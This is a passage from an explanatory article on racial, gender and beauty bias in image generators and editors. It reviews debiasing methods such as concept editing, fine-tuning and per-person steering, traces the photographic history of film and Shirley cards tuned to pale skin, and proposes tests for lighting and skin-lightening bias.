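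FairImagen was also less likely than added prompt words to produce historically inaccurate images. It still drew mostly men for "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith", while the added words introduced some women. The researchers didn't report a similar test for race.

### Giving the model a new default

Changing the weights is the most direct way to replace the default. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this without further training. They edit the cross-attention layers, which multiply each word's embedding by grids of numbers called matrices. For a word such as "doctor", with embedding c, they add adjustable amounts of "white", "Asian", "Black" and so on to get a target output:

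target = W_old × (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here W_old is the existing matrix, each a is the embedding of a racial term and each α is its amount. They then look for the new matrix W that minimises

sum over edited words of ‖Wc − target‖² + sum over protected words of ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

The second sum keeps other words from changing. Because this is a least-squares problem, a formula gives the answer directly, and one edit takes less than a minute. The program then generates pictures, checks the mix, adjusts the amounts and repeats until every share is within five percentage points of its target. It keeps finished occupations from changing while it works on the rest.

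For gender, this cut the average deviation from an even split across 35 jobs from 0.67 to 0.22. For race, Gandikota and colleagues show sample pictures that look more varied, but they give no count because they considered automatic racial labels too error-prone.

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues did count, and they report the best racial result of these early methods. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further, on its own pictures:

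1. Generate a batch of pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a firefighter, a person".
2. Have a classifier estimate the probability of each racial label for each face.
3. Draw labels from the target mix and match them to the faces so that the total change is as small as possible. Repeat with new draws to find each face's most likely target.
4. Adjust the weights to make those targets more probable.

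If the batch were the hundred imaginary firefighters, with equal shares as the target, about 55 of the 80 white ones would get a new label: 15 Black, 19 Asian and 21 Indian. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = average of −log P(target label | face) + λ₁ × change from the original picture + λ₂ × distance from real faces

The average includes only faces with a clear target. The other two parts of the training objective keep the model from damaging the picture to get the right classification. Calculating the exact corrections back through all twenty or so denoising steps made them extremely large, so the researchers left out the effect of each step on the others. They changed only the text encoder, not the image network. Training for race took about 48 hours on eight GPUs.

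They measured racial disparity as the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. With four groups, this measure ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the imaginary firefighter generator scores 0.39. The table shows results for versions meant to balance gender and race together.

| | Fixed wording, new jobs | Free-form prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Phrase about equal treatment | 0.35 | 0.38 |
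| Unified Concept Editing | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning reduced the score from 0.42 to 0.09 on 50 jobs that weren't among the 1,000 used in training. A generator would score 0.42 if one group had 88% of the pictures and the other three shared the rest equally. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.06 by chance on the 80 pictures counted per job. Fine-tuning therefore almost removed the statistical default for these prompts, without adding any words to them.

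The comparison puts Unified Concept Editing at a disadvantage. The method is designed to leave unedited words alone, but Shen and colleagues edited 37 jobs and tested mostly different ones.

They also showed that the target doesn't have to be equal shares. They set a target of 25% older people while balancing gender and race, and got 24.8%. A developer could also set the target to match census proportions. They released the fine-tuned weights as an add-on, so someone who downloads only Stable Diffusion 1.5 still gets the old default.

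### Prompts outside the template

Fine-tuning has a much smaller effect in the second column of the table. Shen and colleagues tested it on 40 job-related captions from a web collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The racial disparity fell only from 0.39 to 0.30, so one group could still make up 70% of the images. The model had learned a new mix for the prompt "a photo of the face of a …, a person", and this carried over only partly to other prompts.

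When the researchers added 150 prompts with different styles and settings to the training, disparity on 19 new prompts fell from 0.37 to 0.19. For descriptions of people, such as "Oil painting of a person wearing colorful fabric", it fell from 0.36 to 0.13. This suggests that a developer could debias most of what users ask for by training on enough of it, but would have to keep checking for kinds of prompts that the training missed.

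In one example close to a neutral prompt, the researchers asked a model fine-tuned only on prompts that named jobs for "A beautiful painting of woman" in a named artist's style. It drew more Asian women than it had before fine-tuning, but not more Black or Indian women. The main racial tests of all these methods also used prompts that named jobs, so they don't show what a debiased model draws for just "a person".

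The labels limit the results too. Shen and colleagues put white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one class because classifiers struggled to tell some of the groups apart. A balanced result means that about a quarter of the pictures were in this combined class, but it doesn't show how many of those people looked white.

Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. Fine-tuning for race alone raised the gender disparity from 0.67 to 0.74. The likely reason, according to Gandikota and colleagues, is that racial terms carry their own gender bias. Stable Diffusion generated men 48% of the time for "a black person" but 96% of the time for "a native american person", so pushing images of a job towards the second term would also push them towards men.

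### Several people in one picture

A model that avoids stereotypes when it draws one person may still follow them when it draws two. Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang tested this for gender in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* by asking DALL·E 3 for two people with contrasting roles. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) reports that over 74% of the pictures matched gender stereotypes about jobs, even where the model went against the stereotype when drawing one person.

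Shen and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned model for images of two or three people with the same job. Racial disparity across all the faces fell from 0.45 to 0.15 for pairs and from 0.44 to 0.19 for groups of three. These figures pool the faces from many pictures, so a generator could score zero by drawing a quarter of its pairs all white, a quarter all Black and so on, without ever mixing races in one picture. And since everyone in a picture had the same job, the test couldn't show whether people of one race get the better job when the jobs differ.

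Work on debiasing models has continued in 2026. *FairFlow* (2026) deals with diffusion transformers, the kind of network inside newer generators such as FLUX, and *HoloFair* (2026) combines an audit with a debiasing method called Fair-GRPO. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tackle the problem of groups by steering each person separately. Their program lets the picture form for a few steps, then uses the network's self-attention to find the outline of each person. It randomly assigns everyone a race and gender, and for the next six steps it calculates an extra update for each person, which it applies only inside that person's outline:

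update = ordinary update + λ × sum over people of outline × (steered update − ordinary update)

The test covered 30 jobs, with two to four people per picture. Racial imbalance is the largest gap between any group's share of all faces and 25%, rescaled so that 1 means only one group appears. Variety ranges from 0, when everyone in a picture has the same race and gender, to 1, when they differ as much as possible.

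| | FLUX.1-Dev: imbalance | FLUX.1-Dev: variety | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large: imbalance | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.748 | 0.524 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| FairImagen | 0.744 | 0.534 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Same push for everyone | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.069 | 0.319 |
| Separate push for each person | 0.299 | 0.794 | 0.306 | 0.832 |

Pushing everyone in a picture the same way nearly equalised the totals, but it made the people within each picture more alike. This method would have ranked first on a count of all the faces. Pushing each person separately gave the most variety, and in side-by-side comparisons, 65 human raters judged those pictures more diverse about nine times in ten. The remaining imbalance of about 0.3 could mean either that one group still had 47% of the faces or that another had only 3%.

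FairImagen substantially changed racial balance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but barely changed it on FLUX.1-Dev, so a method that works on one generator may need rebuilding for another.

Steering each person also repeats the kind of mistake Google made with Gemini, because the program changes people's demographics even when the prompt specifies them, as in "four male doctors". Like Fair Diffusion, it doesn't change the weights, so the default stays the same.

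### Bias that a count can miss

Studies of language show that embeddings can be neutral by one measure and still contain traces of a bias. In older language software, the embedding of "nurse" lay closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers developed ways to remove this difference, but in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined two sets of embeddings altered in this way and found that words with the same original bias still lay close together. For example, "nurse" was still near "receptionist". A simple program could sort the words that had been most biased back into their original male and female groups with more than 85% accuracy.

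Like those methods, FairImagen removes directions from an embedding. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully separate bias from meaning when the two are deeply entangled. They also found that its images of firefighters still skewed male unless they added a push towards women. They attribute this remaining gender bias to a surplus of men in the prompts used to calculate the projection.

None of the debiasing studies described here runs Gonen and Goldberg's test for race. The test would need some adapting, because an image model has to keep information about race to draw "a Black firefighter" on request. Finding race in its embeddings therefore wouldn't prove that a bias had survived. The test would have to check whether jobs whose workers the original model drew as mostly white still cluster together after debiasing, and whether that clustering affects any pictures.

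The closest evidence on race is the weaker result for free-form prompts. Fine-tuning may have hidden an association that new wording brought back, or its effect may never have extended to those prompts. Either explanation is consistent with the scores alone.

A classifier's count can also overstate how well debiasing worked. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the image network instead of the text encoder for gender, the model became better at producing faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. They recommend changing the text encoder partly for this reason. The same could happen with race, since their training also depends on a classifier's labels. Human viewers should therefore check at least a sample of the images.

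To adapt Wan and Chang's test to race, researchers would ask a debiased model for a picture of a CEO and an assistant together, then record the race of the person shown in each job. DALL·E 3's before-and-after pictures suggest why this matters, since they paired success with lighter skin.

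## Lighting, skin and beauty after the faces change

Even if a debiased generator draws white, Black, Asian and Indian firefighters equally often, white is still the aesthetic norm if the lighting, rendering of skin colour and standard of beauty in its images favour pale skin. Counting the faces from each group would not reveal this.

Photographers had this problem long before image generators existed, and engineers have since fixed a good part of it.

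### Film made for pale skin

Dyer gives a chapter of *White* to photography and film lighting. According to *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness*, he found that technicians used a white face, often a woman's, to judge colour and test new equipment. They tuned everything to that face and came to regard photographing anyone else as a problem. Dyer grants that cameras and film seemed to work better for light-skinned people, but says this was "because they were made that way, not because there was no other way".

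Physics explains some of the difference. The Independent's review *Rambo and Iron John think pink* points out that black skin reflects roughly 25% less light than white skin. Photographers measure light in stops, each a doubling or halving, so a 25% loss is less than half a stop. Very dark skin reflects much less light, but a photographer can adjust the exposure for a single face. On *In the Heat of the Night* (1967), the cinematographer Haskell Wexler got a better picture of Sidney Poitier by toning the lights down instead of adding more. Exposing a very dark and a very pale face well in the same picture is harder, but physics doesn't determine which face is exposed correctly.

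Manufacturers also built the preference into the film. *Photography's Other Sensitivities* (Henning, 2024) draws on Brian Winston, who wrote in 1985 that Kodak's chemists of the 1930s set out to make "already pleasing (Caucasian) flesh tones more pleasing than they are in nature". Henning accepts that film had this bias but adds that the materials also had limits nobody chose. The light-sensitive coatings on older film, called emulsions, responded strongly to blue light and weakly to yellow and red, and manufacturers had to correct this with dyes. When new black-and-white film changed how faces looked on screen, Max Factor introduced make-up to suit it.

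Dyer also thought that light carried a moral meaning. *Alex Proyas, Dark City, 1997*, an essay on a personal website, quotes his view that films suggest "a special affinity" between white people and light. A face that seems to glow makes visible the Christian ideal of spirit that he thought had shaped whiteness. Even among white people, film-makers gave women and the upper classes a soft radiance, and men and the lower classes darker tones and harder edges. In *The matter of whiteness*, Dyer suggests that *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), a white supremacist epic about the American South, borrowed Northern light to make the South seem more purely white. Dyer himself lists "the incandescent white faces of the movies" among the very white things he enjoys.

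These readings are harder to check than the claim about film stock. A bright face may look virtuous, but directors had reason to light their stars well whatever the story meant, because a bright face is also easy to see.

### Shirley cards and their replacements

In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), the Canadian communication scholar Lorna Roth describes the reference cards that Kodak supplied to photo labs from the 1940s. Each card showed a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothes, beside colour charts and a grey scale, and lab workers adjusted their printers until her skin looked right. They called her Shirley, and many of the cards carried the word "NORMAL". The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* names an early model as Shirley Page and says that when Kodak began to use other women, they were all white too. A former NBC cameraman told Roth that television crews made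 their final adjustments on a "Colour Girl" who stood in front of the cameras and was always white.

The choice of face mattered because consumer film could record only a narrow range of tones, as 99% Invisible explains. In 1950s group graduation photographs from schools in Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its headquarters, dark-skinned children appeared without visible features beside overexposed white children. The same children looked much better in individual portraits because the photographer could adjust for each child.

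Parents complained, but the executives Roth interviewed said Kodak widened its film's range of browns in the 1960s and 1970s because of other customers. A chocolate company couldn't show the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate in its advertisements, and furniture manufacturers couldn't show their wood grains. Kodak also wanted to sell more film in Japan. In the early 1980s it developed a film for weddings, where black suits stand next to white dresses. A Kodak manager described a consumer film of the 1990s as able "to photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was a coded way of telling customers the film suited dark skin.

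In 1996 and 1997 Kodak produced reference cards showing African, Caucasian and Asian women together, but all three had rather pale complexions. Someone who checked only which races appeared on the cards would have judged them fully diverse and missed the lack of darker skin.

Until the early 1990s, a television studio that wanted the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the pale-skinned interviewer Barbara Walters in the same shot had to film them with separate cameras and merge the pictures. The Dutch electronics company Philips then developed a prototype camera that stored two skin-tone settings, one for darker skin and one for lighter skin, so that neither was the default.

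Google made a similar effort for phones. *Image equity* (Koenigsberger, 2021) describes Real Tone, a set of corrections introduced with the Pixel 6. Google added many more portraits of people of colour to the pictures that train its camera software. It also retuned automatic white balance and exposure, and wrote an algorithm to reduce stray light, which had washed out dark skin more than pale skin. The photographers and film-makers who advised Google rated the phone best among leading models for people of colour, but their verdict is weak evidence of how well Real Tone works because they had helped to design it. The corrections are ordinary engineering, though, and a camera maker can check them by comparing a photo with the person in it.

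### Turning a portrait into "an American person"

Image generators learn from photographs, many of them taken with equipment tuned to pale skin, and could have picked up that norm. Researchers often cite a 2022 experiment as a sign that they did. Wolfe and Caliskan gave VQGAN, an early image generator, portraits from the Chicago Face Database and the words "an American person". CLIP scored how well each picture matched the words, and the program altered the picture to raise the score. After 80 rounds, skin was lighter in every group. In the portraits of Black people, the average brightness of a small patch of forehead had risen by 35%.

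The percentage may exaggerate the difference between groups, because a dark patch starts from a low number. Adding 28 points of brightness takes a dark patch from 80 to 108, a rise of 35%, but a pale one from 180 to 208, a rise of only 16%. A patch could also be brighter because the generator changed the light rather than the skin. It is still plausible that the generator changed the person's race, because it drew white people with blonde hair when asked for "an American person". Developers no longer build generators this way, so the experiment is evidence about CLIP in 2022 and only weak evidence about current products.

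### Editors that lighten skin

Today's editing models change a photograph according to a written instruction. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three that anyone can download. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, and used each model to apply 20 instructions to each portrait, for 5,040 edits in total. One instruction asked for a senior executive in formal business clothes, which is close to what people want from a professional headshot. Others asked for a cleaner, an athlete or a wheelchair user. None of the 20 instructions mentioned race or skin tone.

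Two vision-language models then judged the edits and found lighter skin in 62–71% of them, depending on the editor. They found it in 72–75% of the edits of Black and Indian people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of white people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

The editors often lightened white people too, so some of the effect may come from flattering studio light. The racial disparity is the extra 30 points or so for Black and Indian people, and part of that could arise because pale skin has less room to get lighter.

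Human raters also scored the lightening much lower than the models did. The table gives average scores for the same 500 edits on a five-point scale, where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin.

| Editor | Vision-language models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

On average, people saw about a third as much lightening. But they agreed that the amount differed by race, and the difference between white people and everyone else was statistically significant. Each racial group had only 12 source portraits, though, so a few unusual faces could have moved its average.

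Seo and colleagues then tried adding a description of the person's skin tone, features and hair to the instruction, without naming a race. With FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the race-change score, on a five-point scale, by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people, but by only 0.06 for white people, whose apparent race had hardly changed without the description. This result is closer to whiteness as an unmarked default than anything in the skin-tone figures. A Black user who asks to look like an executive may have to describe their own face in order to keep it, which a white user does not have to do. The extra words also made the editors somewhat worse at making the requested change.

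Seo and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and they didn't test the editors inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Beauty that nobody requested

In the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI wrote that the model defaults to people who match "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". The company warned that such pictures could encourage dissatisfaction with real bodies and play down cultural differences. It gave no figures and didn't say whose looks those ideals are based on. OpenAI tried to reduce demographic bias by having ChatGPT describe more varied people, but this could still have produced firefighters of every race who were all conventionally attractive.

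Other research suggests that conventional beauty ideals favour light skin. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) summarises earlier findings that datasets and models are biased towards youth, whiteness and conventional attractiveness. *INFELM* (2025), a comparison of several generators, reports that prompts such as "a pleasant person" tend to produce light skin. But these prompts don't separate who appears from how they look, since a generator can respond to them by drawing more white people.

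Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, avoided this by naming the group in the prompt. They asked 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 for people of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups in eight occupations. The prompts, such as one for a Nigerian female doctor, never mentioned looks. They were similar to the prompts an image model receives after a rewriter adds a demographic word. Three programs trained on human judgements then scored the faces for attractiveness.

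On both of the main measures, white faces outscored Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 generators. White faces ranked first on one measure and Korean faces ranked first on another, while Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces took the bottom three places on all three measures. The study therefore supports the claim that generators make Black and African people less conventionally attractive more strongly than it supports the claim that they treat white looks as the single ideal.

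The scoring programs could themselves be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The table shows how far white faces outscored Black ones, in standard deviations. The last column adjusts for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur.

| Measure | Photographs | Generated faces | Generated faces, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
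| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gap is larger among generated faces on every measure, so a fixed preference for white faces in the programs can't explain all of it. Lighter skin doesn't explain much of it. Adding 38 more features, such as hair and make-up, left 77% of the original gap on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. Adding them removed the gap on the third measure, but there the extra features came from the same program as the attractiveness score, so they may have absorbed the gap.

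A program can still score faces inaccurately when they differ from those it was trained on. SCUT's developers trained it only on Asian and white faces, with ratings from people in China, and its scores correlated at just 0.48 with those of the study's 550 American raters. Those raters found the faces from each of the 23 generators they could compare more attractive than photographs. This held within each of six broad racial groups, so generators seem to make everybody look more attractive, though probably not equally.

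The study can't show where the inequality comes from. One possible source is the software that developers use to score pictures for visual appeal when choosing training data. Alvero and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by J. Taylor and others that found this software rates pictures of some demographic groups more highly than others. A developer who keeps only high-scoring pictures relies on the score somewhat as photo labs relied on the Shirley card.

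Flattering faces can also affect how viewers judge other people. In a hiring experiment with 570 American adults, those who had looked at eight AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to interview, while those who had looked at ordinary photographs advanced 77.4% of the same candidates. The researchers had picked the generated faces for their attractiveness, so typical generated faces may have a weaker effect.

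### Telling skin from light

Lighter skin in an image doesn't necessarily reflect a whiter norm, since lighting and make-up also change measured skin colour. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* notes that generators often add cinematic lighting and colour grading. Skin lightening is easier to test for in an edited photograph than in a generated person, because the photograph's subject has real skin to compare with.

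One could photograph people holding a plain grey card, much like the grey scale on a Shirley card, and have an editor turn each of them into an executive. The recorded brightness of a surface depends on the light and on how much of it the surface reflects, so under even lighting the light cancels out:

skin brightness ÷ card brightness = skin reflectance ÷ card reflectance

Suppose the skin starts at 80 and the card at 100, on a scale proportional to light, and the edit raises the skin to 108. If the card rises to 135, the ratio of skin to card is still 0.8 and only the light has changed. If the card stays at 100, the editor has lightened the skin. An editor might repaint the card inconsistently, so human viewers should check the results too.

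Generated people need a different test, with prompts that are identical except for the racial term: "a photo of a white firefighter", "a photo of a Black firefighter" and so on. Alvero and colleagues' prompts come close, but they scored only attractiveness. Mucher and colleagues measured skin tone and similarity within groups, but their prompts didn't name race, so the Black and white faces they compared often came from different prompts. A fuller test would use several hundred pictures per term, across many jobs and with the same starting noise where possible, and would score four things:

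- Exposure: how much of the face is too dark or too bright to show detail.
- Contrast: the range of tones within the face, and how clearly it stands out from the background.
- Setting: how viewers describe the place, clothes and mood when the face is covered.
- Variety: how much the pictures for one term differ in expression, pose and surroundings.

Average brightness isn't on the list because dark skin should look dark. If only the settings differed, the problem would be stereotyping rather than a lighting norm.

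The Rochester graduation photographs suggest one more condition, with a Black firefighter and a white one in the same picture. If Black firefighters lose facial detail beside white ones, while the white ones look as good as they do alone, the generator is lighting the scene for pale skin. To test beauty, one could prompt an image editor to make each firefighter "more attractive" and compare the result with a neutral edit, such as a new shirt colour. Any extra lightening of skin or narrowing of noses would come from the request for beauty. Running these tests on a generator before and after debiasing would show whether the developer had changed anything besides who appears.
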